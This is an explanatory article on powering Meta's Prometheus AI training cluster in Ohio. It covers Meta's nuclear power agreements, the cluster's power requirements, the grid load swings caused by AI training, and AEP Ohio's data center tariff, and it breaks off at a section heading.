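# Powering Meta's Prometheus AI Cluster in New Albany, Ohio

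## What Prometheus is and how a data center gets its electricity

Prometheus is a cluster of computers for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, is building it in New Albany, Ohio, just outside Columbus. Meta calls it a gigawatt-scale cluster, meaning that at full size it would draw roughly as much electricity as one large nuclear reactor produces. In January 2026, Meta announced agreements with three nuclear companies, Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower, for a total of up to 6.6 gigawatts (GW), and said Prometheus would be among the operations to benefit. About a third of that total comes from reactors that have run for decades. Prometheus is already running, but most of the remaining power depends on reactors that have not been built.

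### From web traffic to AI training

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an article on Meta's engineering blog, describes New Albany two years earlier as a conventional data center site running web traffic. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the new plan on 14 July 2025. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025), he wrote that Prometheus was the first of several planned clusters and was "coming online in '26". He also cited a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Meta would be the first AI lab to bring a cluster of more than 1 GW online, according to TechRadar's *Meta unveils new plans for multi-gigawatt datacenter clusters the size of Manhattan*. A later cluster, Hyperion, is to grow to 5 GW over several years.

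Meta is building Prometheus in phases. By October 2026 it had finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models, a family of general-purpose AI models that includes the new Muse Wonder. The cluster then had hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and Meta intends to expand it to about a million. Miles of optical fiber link the buildings so the chips can work as one machine.

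Because the computers work as one machine, a fault in a single computer can slow or halt the whole job. Lee and colleagues report that the Muse Wonder training runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop roughly every half hour. A power failure would be a much larger interruption of the same kind, which is probably one reason Meta values firm power so highly. Firm power is the industry's term for power that is available at any hour.

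The hardware sits partly in older data halls, partly in new buildings that Meta designed for AI, and partly in tents, which the company calls rapid deployment structures. The tents take about three months to build, according to *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026). By contrast, Vistra (2026) estimates that raising the output of three operating nuclear plants it owns will take about nine years. This difference in timing largely explains how Meta has sought electricity for New Albany.

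### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it, and it is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 MW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*. Energy is power multiplied by time. R Street's *Physical characteristics of energy* gives the example of a generator that produces 100 MW for two hours, which yields 200 megawatt-hours (MWh). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours and is the usual unit for the yearly consumption of a very large customer.

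The two quantities are easy to confuse because people often convert both into numbers of homes. The average American household uses about 900 kilowatt-hours a month, according to R Street. Over the 730 hours in a month, that averages about 1.2 kilowatts, so a constant 1 GW would match the average use of about 810,000 homes. The utility industry's rule of thumb is slightly lower, at 750,000 homes per gigawatt, and is the basis for the "5 million homes" in CBS News' *Meta signs 3 deals for nuclear energy to power AI data centers*.

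Plants with the same rating in gigawatts can deliver different amounts of energy over a year. A reactor runs near full output day and night for most of the year, while a solar farm reaches full output for a few hours on a clear day. Each of TerraPower's planned Natrium reactors produces a steady 345 MW, and a store of heat beside it can raise the plant's output to 500 MW for over five hours, according to TerraPower (2026). The store helps meet peak demand on a hot evening but adds no energy overall, because the heat came from the same reactor earlier in the day. Eight Natrium plants therefore count as 2.8 GW of continuous supply, although TerraPower also advertises a peak of 4 GW.

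In electricity markets, capacity means a generator's commitment to be available when the grid needs it. Power plant owners sell capacity separately from the energy they produce. In the region that includes Ohio, they sell it mainly through an auction that sets a payment in dollars per MW per day for a future year. A gas plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days may earn much of its income this way, because the payment is for being available. Large customers end up paying for both the energy they use and their share of the capacity.

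Companies also use "capacity" to mean the most power a plant can produce. Vistra says its Perry reactor in Ohio has "a capacity of 1,268 MW", which means it produces 1,268 MWh of energy in an hour at full output. Perry's commitment to be available is a separate product with its own price. When Vistra announced that Meta was buying "nuclear energy and capacity", it meant both the energy and this commitment.

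### Who runs the grid and who owns the wires

Ohio is part of a regional grid managed by PJM Interconnection (PJM), which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM runs the wholesale market where generators sell electricity, manages the high-voltage network and plans its expansion. It serves more than 67 million people, according to PJM's *Who We Are*. It owns no power lines or generators, and PJM (2024) compares its role to that of air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft they don't own. At the time, it coordinated 88,185 miles of high-voltage line and more than 1,400 generating sources with a combined capacity of about 180,000 MW.

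PJM's work is largely to keep supply equal to demand from moment to moment. When a plant shuts down unexpectedly or a heat wave increases air conditioning use, PJM instructs other plants to produce more. All the plants feed a common network, and no one can trace the electricity on it from a particular plant to a particular customer. A data center in New Albany draws on the same mix as the houses around it.

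AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, is the local utility. It owns the wires, transformers and substations that bring electricity from the high-voltage network to homes and businesses in its part of the state, including New Albany, and it meters their use. Ohio customers can choose which company sells them the energy, but their local utility delivers it whichever seller they choose.

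A new data center therefore needs enough generation somewhere in PJM and a big enough connection from AEP Ohio. A contract with a reactor's owner can help with generation, at least over time, but it does not enlarge the connection, which limits how much power the data center can draw from the grid.

### Buying electricity and receiving it

Large companies usually contract with power plants through a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term commitment to buy a plant's output. A PPA usually does not involve a wire from the plant to the buyer. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguishes two forms of PPA in its guidance on renewable energy, and the same structures work for nuclear plants.

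Under a physical power purchase agreement, the buyer takes title to the electricity. The plant may be on the buyer's own land, or it may feed the grid at one point while the buyer draws power at another. If the electricity is delivered through the grid, the plant and the buyer must be in the same power market, according to EPA's *Physical PPA*.

In a financial, or virtual, agreement, the buyer and the plant's owner agree on a fixed price, but the owner sells the electricity into the wholesale market instead of delivering it to the buyer. EPA's *Financial PPA* uses a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour as an example. If the market price is 7 cents, the buyer pays the owner the missing 3 cents. If it is 13 cents, the owner pays the buyer the extra 3. Either way, the owner ends up with 10 cents and can borrow against that income. The buyer is protected against price swings and usually gets the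 certificates that entitle it to claim the plant's clean power as its own, but it still has to buy electricity for its buildings from someone else.

Meta's power contracts can be with plants far from its data centers. Its first nuclear contract, signed in June 2025, is a 20-year agreement with Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, for the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois. The agreement covers 1,121 MW and starts in June 2027, when a state subsidy that had kept the plant open runs out. It also supports a 30 MW increase in output. Constellation (2025) said that the power would continue to flow onto the local grid, and that Meta was buying the plant's "clean energy attributes" to help match all of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. *Constellation and Meta PPA*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the contract as virtual. Clinton is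 in the territory of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, outside the PJM market that serves New Albany.

For this kind of matching, Meta adds up the electricity it uses and buys claims on an equal amount of clean generation, which may be in another state. Meta's *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024) reports on this basis that the company has matched its global operations with 100% clean and renewable energy since 2020. Under this accounting, a data center can still physically run on gas.

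Some of Prometheus's electricity comes from gas plants next door. A behind-the-meter plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter and supplies the customer without using the utility's lines. One such plant, the 200 MW Socrates South, was operating by October 2026, according to *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), a call to oppose another gas plant.

If a plant behind the meter fails, the data center immediately loses that power and must replace it from the grid or a spare generator, or shut machines down. When Perry shuts down to refuel, PJM calls on other plants, so the power supply in New Albany doesn't change and the effect on Meta is only financial.

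### The announcement of 9 January 2026

The nuclear agreements grew out of a request for proposals that Meta announced in December 2024. Meta sought developers to add 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear generation in the United States, with deliveries from the early 2030s. It said that nuclear projects need more capital than wind or solar farms, take longer and face more regulation, so a buyer has to join them earlier. This helps explain why two of the three agreements that followed go beyond a promise to buy electricity and include money for development.

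Meta announced all three together on 9 January 2026, "supporting up to 6.6 GW of new and existing clean energy by 2035". The table breaks down that total.

| Company | Source of the power | Amount | Status in January 2026 | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio | 2,176 MW | Operating | From late 2026 |
| Vistra | Uprates at Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley (Pennsylvania) | 433 MW | Only announced | 2031 to 2034 |
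| Oklo | New Aurora reactors in Pike County, Ohio | Up to 1,200 MW | Only announced | From 2030 at the earliest, in full by 2034 |
| TerraPower | Up to eight new Natrium reactors, no site chosen | Up to 2,800 MW | Only announced | From 2032 at the earliest, the rest by 2035 |
| Total | | Up to 6,609 MW | | |

An uprate is an increase in the licensed output of an existing reactor, usually through new equipment. The total of 6,609 MW rounds to Meta's figure of 6.6 GW. Oklo and TerraPower account for 4,000 MW, or about 60%, all of which would come from reactors not yet built. The existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse makes up 33%, and the uprates make up the remaining 7%.

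Some of this power is more firmly committed than the rest. Under the Vistra agreements, Meta buys power from plants with long operating records. The Oklo agreement lets Meta prepay for power, helping to fund the first phase. With TerraPower, Meta is funding early work on two reactors that would produce 690 MW, and it holds rights to the energy of up to six more. Those six would supply about 2,100 MW, nearly a third of the 6.6 GW total, but neither company has publicly committed to building them, so the total is best read as a maximum. It excludes Clinton, for which Meta had already signed an agreement.

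The 4 GW of possible new reactors equals the top of the range Meta requested in December 2024. However, the largest block of power available before 2030 is the existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse.

### What "for Prometheus" means

Much of the press presented the agreements as a power supply for the cluster. CBS News reported that they were for nuclear power "for its Prometheus AI data center", and Dalton (2026), in *Meta Announces 6.6 GW Of Nuclear Energy Projects To Power AI Revolution*, wrote that the arrangements "are for" Prometheus. Meta itself said, more loosely, that the projects would "deliver power to the grids that support our operations, including our Prometheus supercluster". Some of the trade press kept Meta's wording, including World Nuclear News in *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*.

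Meta's version is the accurate one. None of the three announcements describes a line from a reactor to New Albany, and Vistra said the electricity from its plants "will continue to go to the grid for all electricity users". The 6.6 GW total is also more than six times what a 1 GW cluster could use. The agreements differ in their link to Ohio. Oklo's campus would be in the state and within PJM. Urvi Parekh, Meta's head of global energy, named the New Albany cluster when describing the campus in the press release that appears in Powering It All's *Oklo, Meta Announce Agreement in Support of Nuclear Energy Development* (2026). TerraPower promised only plants "in the United States", and reactors outside PJM would do as little for the supply at New Albany as Clinton does.

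Meta had trained the Muse models at Prometheus before any of the contracted 6.6 GW was due to be delivered. Vistra expected deliveries from Perry to begin in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. These deliveries won't change the cluster's physical supply, because both reactors were feeding the PJM grid long before Meta signed.

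The agreements may still affect which plants get built or stay open. Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley were headed for retirement as recently as 2020, and Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said Meta's commitment gave the company the certainty it needed to invest in them. If the uprates and the Ohio reactors go ahead, PJM will have more electricity in the 2030s than it otherwise would for all its customers, including Prometheus. Until then, the cluster adds to demand faster than the agreements add to supply. Jesse Jenkins, an energy systems expert at Princeton University, warned that bringing Prometheus online without new generation would probably raise electricity prices across the region, the news agency UNB reported.

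## How much electricity the cluster needs

Once complete, Prometheus "will deliver 1-gigawatt of capacity", according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog. This figure could refer to the power for the AI chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole site, including cooling. The whole site draws about twice as much power as its chips. Whether a gigawatt can power a million GPUs, Meta's other headline figure, depends largely on which meaning applies.

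### What "1 gigawatt" refers to

IT power is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment draw. Almost all of it turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. A site that draws 120 MW to run 100 MW of computing equipment has a PUE of 1.2.

Operators usually report PUE as a yearly average, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. But anyone planning a power supply needs the peak ratio, on a hot afternoon when the cooling works hardest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, assumes in its *Methodology* a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for other operators.

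The best clue to what Meta means comes from a paper by its own engineers, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 150 MW data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. The paper calls it part of a "larger 1 GW AI cluster buildout", which is presumably Prometheus. The data center has 60 main switchboards across five buildings, and Meta has historically allotted 2.5 MW of IT power to each, which comes to exactly 150 MW before cooling. For this site, Meta planned on about 3 MW per switchboard, with 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems, so the whole site could draw about 180 MW.

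If Meta measures the full cluster the same way, the gigawatt is IT power, and the site needs up to 1.2 GW including cooling. It may need slightly more in summer, because cooling demand briefly exceeded the planned level in the hottest months at the switchboard for which Ardestani and colleagues show measurements.

### From one rack to a million GPUs

Meta installs its GPUs in systems of 72 that work as a single unit, as Lee and colleagues describe. In the GB200 version, each system fills two racks (tall server cabinets) with 36 GPUs each.

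Meta budgets 49.2 kilowatts (kW) for one of these racks. The GPUs account for 34.6 kW, at 960 watts each including memory. Processors, network cards, internal switches, fans and conversion losses bring the total to about 56 kW, which Meta cuts by roughly a tenth because the parts rarely all peak together. Two racks therefore need 98.4 kW. That agrees with a remark by Manish Kadakia, Meta's vice president of infrastructure. *A Data Center Has 4 Core Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports him as saying that AI racks of 100 kW or more are replacing racks that draw about 10 kW.

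IT power also includes the network that links the GPUs across racks (11.1 kW per system), cooling units beside the racks (about 1.6 kW per rack), and supporting servers for storage and data processing (about 10% of the racks' power). The table shows the total for a million GPUs.

| What the figure includes | Per 72-GPU system | Per GPU | A million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 69 kW | 0.96 kW | 0.96 GW |
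| Complete racks | 98 kW | 1.37 kW | 1.37 GW |
| Racks and the network between them | 110 kW | 1.52 kW | 1.52 GW |
| All IT power | 123 kW | 1.70 kW | 1.70 GW |
| Whole site, at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 147 kW | 2.04 kW | 2.04 GW |

We can check this sum against the 150 MW site. At 1.70 kW each, 83,000 GPUs need 141 MW, and Meta reserves a fixed 10 MW for the site, which brings the total to 151 MW. Dividing 150 MW by 83,000 gives 1.8 kW per GPU, so the estimate in the table may be a little low.

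One gigawatt therefore can't power a million GB200 GPUs, unless it covers only the chips. It can power about 590,000 if it covers all the IT equipment, and about 490,000 if it covers the whole site. The whole-site figure is close to what the trade press expected in 2025, when Wccftech's *Meta Is Building the World Largest AI Cluster* put the cluster at up to 500,000 GB200 or newer GB300 chips.

A GB200 GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta holds it well below that. Ardestani and colleagues estimated that lowering the limit to 1,000 watts would reduce a GPU's performance by 5% and its power use by 16.7%. Meta could then run more GPUs on the same supply, and the cluster would do 9% more work. At 900 watts, the gain falls to 6%. Meta planned on 960 watts and later raised the limit to 1,020, after measurements showed that the racks had spare power capacity. No realistic limit would let the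 supply support a million GPUs, however, because the other equipment takes about 0.7 kW per GPU, which would leave each chip with roughly a quarter of the power it uses now.

Different chips wouldn't close the gap either. Meta calculated that the same 150 MW could run 108,000 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs, or 1.4 kW each, so a million of them would need 1.4 GW. The GB200 does far more work per watt but draws more power per chip. Meta expects the first of Nvidia's next systems, the Vera Rubin NVL72, soon. If it draws even more power per chip, a million GPUs will need more than the table shows.

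More than 11% of the GPUs at Prometheus are idle because they have failed or are waiting as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian-language report that cites The Register. Even if the idle chips drew no power, a million GPUs would still need about 1.5 GW of IT power.

The figures of a million GPUs and one gigawatt could still be consistent if the million refers to H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the computing speed of the newer chips. Analysts often use this measure, and Epoch AI expects Prometheus to have about 1.16 million H100 equivalents once the site reaches 1 GW of IT power. But Meta's phrase, "roughly 1 million distributed GPUs", seems to mean actual chips. If so, Meta will need about 2 GW for the whole site, and "gigawatt-scale" is only a loose description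 of its size.

### Energy over a year

A constant load of 1 GW, enough for about 810,000 homes, uses 8.76 TWh a year. Ohio uses roughly 150 TWh a year, so Prometheus would add nearly 6% to the state's consumption. A million GPUs drawing 2.04 GW around the clock would use nearly 18 TWh a year, or about 12% of Ohio's current consumption.

Real consumption will be lower. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically average 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For a 1 GW site, that means 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year.

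Prometheus will probably be near the top of that range. Ardestani and colleagues say that power has become scarcer than chips, and that leaving it unused costs Meta more in lost computing than the electricity bill does. Meta has therefore written software called Dimmer that lets it run closer to the limit. When the load on a switchboard or panel approaches 97% of its rating, Dimmer slightly lowers the power of all the GPUs fed by that equipment, so the training job slows a little instead of stopping. Meta still can't use 5% to 10% of the available power, because it can't spread the racks perfectly evenly and the fullest switchboards set the limit for the whole job.

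### Independent estimates of the site

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* record, last updated on 2 October 2026, estimates the operating site's IT power at 471 MW. At 1.8 kW per GPU, that would supply about 260,000 GPUs, which is consistent with Meta's "hundreds of thousands". The table shows Epoch's estimates and projections, including a column for the whole site's power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

| Date | Buildings added | IT power | Whole site | Status in Epoch's record |
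|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | First six buildings | 368 MW | 442 MW | Operating |
| August 2026 | Four tents | 471 MW | 565 MW | Operating |
| November 2026 | Eight more tents | 676 MW | 811 MW | Built, awaiting power |
| July 2027 | Three buildings of the data center company Vantage | 868 MW | 1,042 MW | Under construction |
| July 2028 | Last six tents | 1,022 MW | 1,226 MW | Built, awaiting power |

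On these projections, Prometheus will pass 1 GW in mid-2027 if the figure includes cooling, and a year later if it covers only IT power. Both dates are later than the most optimistic forecasts. The newsletter measuredai, in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, forecast that Meta and its neighbor Google would have "1 GW each by 2026". Epoch's own projection has also fallen. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), published in January, cites an Epoch projection of more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. That figure may have included cooling, but even at a PUE of 1.4, the 676 MW that Epoch now expects would come to less than 950 MW, and so large a difference points to a real delay.

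A lack of electricity accounts for part of the delay. In late August, 12 tents in the north of the site appeared complete but had no power. Epoch's projection of 676 MW by 30 November assumed that both gas plants beside the cluster would be fully running by then.

Epoch estimates the IT power of most sites from how much heat their cooling equipment can remove. Its researchers calculate this by identifying the equipment in satellite images and counting the units and their fans. They check the power estimate against permits, company statements and the likely number of chips. For Prometheus, they also had infrared drone video from 31 August. The roof vents of four of the six southern tents (67%) were hot, and about 69% of the turbine capacity at the adjacent gas plant was running, so the two observations support each other.

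Epoch reckons that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure for the 471 MW estimate could be anywhere from about 340 to 660 MW. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much power, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Its record for Prometheus lists the type of cooling as unknown. The estimated order in which buildings start up is probably more reliable than the power estimate for each one, because it depends mainly on visible construction.

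### Why training makes the load hard to serve

In a data center that serves web traffic, the load changes slowly because many unrelated requests average out. During training, however, the GPUs work in step. Each calculates its share of the problem, then they exchange results before starting the next round. If the exchange takes too long to overlap fully with the calculation, GPUs across the cluster wait, and their power use drops at the same moment, then rises when they resume. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that power use changes more when jobs start, stop or save their progress, and that a GPU's draw can swing from peak to idle within milliseconds.

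Meta had this problem before Prometheus. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* quotes the team behind Meta's earlier Llama models, which described instant fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts". At the 150 MW site in New Albany, the load would fall by 66 MW if all 83,000 GPUs dropped by 800 watts at once. Actual swings should be somewhat smaller, because even synchronized GPUs are a few milliseconds apart.

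*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) explains that swings like these, when they happen within seconds or minutes, strain the reserves that grid operators use to balance supply and demand. The fastest swings disturb voltage and can damage transformers and generators. At the conference Saxena covered, David Skeans of the equipment maker Legrand said that backup equipment inside the data center may mistake a sudden swing for a fault.

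The rhythm of the cluster's power demand matters as well as its size. After a disturbance, the heavy spinning generators on a large grid tend to speed up and slow down slightly relative to one another at certain natural frequencies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines what happens when a training load pulses at one of these frequencies. Each pulse can reinforce the last, so even a modest load can set off oscillations across the system. The paper models three typical patterns: brief dips while GPUs synchronize, bursts of work with short idle gaps, and a steady on-off square wave. Answering users' requests with a finished model tends to cause smaller swings in demand than training does, because fewer servers work in step.

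### How operators smooth the swings

The cheapest remedy to install is software that gives the GPUs pointless calculations whenever real work pauses. Ardestani and colleagues tested a version of this at Meta. They decided against a program that would start only when power dipped, because it would have required major changes to PyTorch, the software Meta uses to write its training programs, and the site's power sensors were too slow to trigger it. They chose one that runs all the time and backs off when it detects that it is competing with real work. It can draw almost 800 watts per GPU. On a training cluster spanning the whole site, it eliminated the pulses and slowed the application by less than 3%.

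Dummy work wastes electricity to keep consumption level. SemiAnalysis put its yearly cost at tens of millions of dollars for a gigawatt-scale cluster. That is small compared with the price of the chips, but the dummy work adds to demand in a region already short of generating capacity.

Storage in the racks avoids most of this waste by charging when the GPUs pause and discharging when they resume. Jensen and colleagues at Stanford University combined storage with electrical filters that remove the fastest fluctuations. Their system works without changes to the training software, but they tested it on a prototype rated at 10 kW, about a tenth of the power of one of Meta's 72-GPU systems. Nvidia also advertises 20 times more energy storage in the Vera Rubin NVL72 "to keep power steady". Meta will probably gain some of this protection when its Vera Rubin systems arrive, depending on how much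 it changes Nvidia's design.

Larger batteries can do the same job for a whole site. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* proposes a mix of storage types under predictive control, and xAI has installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at its Colossus cluster in Memphis. According to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, satellite images show 90 battery containers at the two gas plants at New Albany, with an estimated output of 173 MW.

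Batteries may matter more there than on the grid, because neither plant has a grid connection to help absorb the swings. Epoch's figures imply about 154 MW of IT power in the six tents beside each plant, close to the size of the site that Ardestani and colleagues studied. A 66 MW swing would be about a third of one plant's 200 MW rating.

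## The local utility connection and its limits

Meta's older buildings at New Albany draw power from the grid through AEP Ohio. The two gas plants supply only the buildings beside them, and others on the campus have grid connections, according to Cleanview. Meta broke ground on the first of the older buildings in 2017. Amazon, Google and other companies followed, and their campuses now cover thousands of previously undeveloped acres, according to Chapman's *Hollow Promises in Ohio's Silicon Heartland* (2026). All of them rely on the same high-voltage network.

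Connecting a large data center takes years of planning and construction. PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2023) gives the example of an unnamed customer in Columbus that wanted extra connections at 138 kilovolts (kV), for about 200 MW at first and up to 675 MW later. AEP presented the request to PJM in October 2022 and was still presenting its solution in December 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole site could draw about 440 MW in January 2026. The first gas plant still had unfinished turbines in April, so unless Meta was running temporary generators, nearly all of that power came from AEP Ohio. Meta probably reserved this capacity before March 2023, when the utility stopped signing agreements with new data centers in the area. If so, Meta started Prometheus largely on grid capacity it had secured before planning the cluster.

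### Why another gigawatt was a problem

Central Ohio no longer has any power plants that PJM controls, so it has to import its electricity over a network of 765 kV lines, the highest voltage in use in the United States. AEP Ohio explained this to the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). Walmart (2025) attached PUCO's July 2025 order in the case to a filing in Florida. Each new load pushes the lines closer to their limits and lowers the voltage at the receiving end. If a line then fails, the others must carry its share, and in the worst case the voltage collapses and causes blackouts.

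Kamran Ali, who heads transmission planning at AEP Ohio's parent company, testified that central Ohio's peak demand was about 4,000 MW, including 600 MW for data centers. Customers had signed agreements for another 4,400 MW by 2030, including 4,000 MW for data centers. Utility Dive reported in May 2024 that the existing network could handle that much. But more than 50 customers had asked for a further 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. AEP Ohio's largest customers had previously been factories with peaks of a few hundred megawatts, but several companies were now each considering loads of a gigawatt or more.

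AEP's planners tested loads above a total of 10,000 MW. An extra 1,500 MW overloaded equipment and caused voltage problems throughout the region, which the utility expected might take one large new line to fix. An extra 4,500 MW would require three new 765 kV lines. Existing demand and signed agreements came to only 8,400 MW. That seems to leave room for another gigawatt, though the two totals may not cover the same area. The commission concluded that the network could not reliably serve anything beyond the agreements already signed. Meta was also competing with many other companies for any capacity that remained.

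Cost estimates for the new lines varied widely. A witness for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, estimated that one line would cost $1.2 billion in present value over 40 years. AMP and Buckeye Power (2025), which supply municipal utilities and rural cooperatives, warned that 4,500 MW of new load could conceivably require $10 billion of transmission. AEP said connecting the load already under contract would cost a fraction of what connecting the next batch would, according to the Columbus Dispatch (2024). The 765 kV lines in this testimony were estimates of what the region would need, and PJM had not yet approved them.

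### The pause on new connections

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing service agreements with new data centers in central Ohio. Companies with signed agreements kept them, and others could join a first-come, first-served queue. AEP Ohio told the affected companies about the pause but did not notify the commission until May 2024, when it applied for special terms for data centers. Google complained about this delay of more than a year. The pause lasted 28 months, and the Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) criticizes AEP Ohio for imposing it without the commission's prior approval.

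Meta opposed the pause through a subsidiary, Sidecat LLC. Sidecat argued that Ohio law requires a utility to supply enough electricity to meet its customers' needs, and that AEP Ohio had not justified its refusal. The utility had produced only a one-page summary of three load scenarios, and Sidecat wanted the studies behind it, along with possible solutions, costs and timetables. It also doubted the 30,000 MW of requests, saying they rested on vague statements of interest. Sidecat accepted that adding more load could threaten reliability.

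AEP Ohio replied that its duty to serve has reasonable limits. It said a study in the summer of 2023 had shown that more load could cause a voltage collapse unless it reinforced the grid. It also argued that accepting only part of the load data centers requested would have left those customers without adequate service.

The commission sided with the utility. It wrote that the lack of a study during the pause did not concern it, because the pause itself implied that AEP Ohio knew of a problem. That reasoning is circular and hard to reconcile with AEP Ohio's account of a study in 2023. The signed agreements are better evidence of a problem, since they would already have more than doubled the region's peak demand. But Meta had reason to ask for the full studies, because without them no outsider could check how much capacity was left.

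### Two rival proposals

In October 2024, the two sides each filed a settlement (PUCO, 2025). Sidecat signed the first, along with Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition, several energy companies and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group. AEP Ohio signed the second with the commission's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (the state's advocate for residential customers), Walmart and two other groups. The commission adopted the second on 9 July 2025, with one change to the collateral rules. The vote was 5–0, according to the commission's minutes (PUCO, 2025).

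| Term | Data center companies' proposal | Approved tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New loads above 50 MW in any industry, if AEP Ohio proves a local shortage of transmission | New data centers above 25 MW, and expansions of more than 25 MW |
| Maximum share of reserved capacity a customer must pay for | 75% to 85%, lower for longer contracts | 85% |
| Length of contract | Up to 4 years of ramp-up, then 8, 10 or 12 years | Up to 4 years of ramp-up, then 8 years |
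| Early exit | After year 5 for one year's charges, or after year 7 or 9 for free on longer contracts | After 5 years at full load, for three years' minimum charges |
| Capacity a customer may pass to another | Up to 50% | Up to 25%, with conditions |

The companies' main objection was that the tariff singled out data centers. Ohio law forbids utilities from charging customers differently for the same service under the same conditions, and a factory drawing 100 MW strains a line as much as a data center drawing the same amount. AEP's sister company in Indiana had agreed to terms that covered all large customers.

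The commission answered that the law permits different treatment when there is a reasonable basis for it. Data centers run near full power day and night, so they can't shift their demand to quieter hours as some factories can. They also accounted for nearly all the growth, and a downturn in their industry could reduce power use at many of them at once. The risk of such a downturn is the more convincing argument, because it explains why a hundred data centers pose a greater financial risk than a hundred unrelated factories. The commission also cited special tariffs in Idaho, Arkansas and Wyoming, but those dealt with cryptocurrency miners, who can relocate far more easily than Meta can.

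The two sides also disagreed about how large a minimum payment the new lines required. The Data Center Coalition's witness calculated that 6,407 MW of new load, paying for 60% of its reserved capacity over eight years, would bring in $2.1 billion in present value, well above the $1.2 billion cost of a new line. AEP Ohio objected that he had counted one line when the region might need three. At his price, three lines would cost $3.6 billion, and even an 85% minimum would bring in only about $3 billion over eight years. Revenue would be higher if customers used more than the minimum, but his calculation doesn't show that a 60% minimum would have been enough.

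### What a customer must pay

Under the tariff, AEP Ohio bills a data center each month for at least a minimum demand, in megawatts, so the customer helps pay for the wires even when its machines are idle. AEP described the rule as requiring data centers to pay for at least 85% of "the energy they are subscribed to use", but the minimum applies to power, not energy.

The minimum share of reserved capacity that a customer must pay for rises with the size of the reservation. It is 60% for a customer that reserves just over 25 MW and 72.5%, or about 36 MW, for one that reserves 50 MW. It reaches its limit of 85% at about 117 MW. The old minimum was 60% for all large customers, according to Utility Dive, although the law firm Vorys puts it at 65%. A second rule can raise the bill further by requiring the customer to pay for at least 85% of its highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months.

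Suppose a data center reserves 300 MW but uses only 150 MW after its ramp-up. It pays for 255 MW, or 70% more than it uses. Under the old 60% minimum, it would have paid for 180 MW.

The Data Center Coalition's calculation implies transmission charges of at least $5,700 per MW per month. At that rate, the 255 MW minimum would cost roughly $17 million a year, including $7 million for capacity that the customer doesn't use. The customer would pay an exit fee of about $52 million to leave early.

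Leaving early doesn't save the customer any minimum charges. With a four-year ramp-up, the customer can first leave after year nine, when three years of the contract remain, and the exit fee equals three years of minimum charges. It can reduce the fee if AEP Ohio finds another data center to take over some of the customer's capacity. The tariff allows this for up to a quarter of that capacity, as long as the customer makes no profit on the transfer.

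The customer must also post collateral worth half of its minimum charges under the contract, unless its credit ratings are at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's. According to Vorys, the customer also needs cash of more than ten times the collateral for the exemption. In the example, half of the charges for the eight years after the ramp-up is about $70 million. The commission's one change allows a financial sponsor to provide the collateral if the sponsor also signs the contract.

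These sums are small for a company that fills its buildings with GPUs, but they matter much more to a developer that reserves power before finding a tenant. Meta's older buildings probably remain on the previous terms, because the tariff exempts data centers with earlier agreements unless they expand by more than 25 MW.

### How far the requests fell

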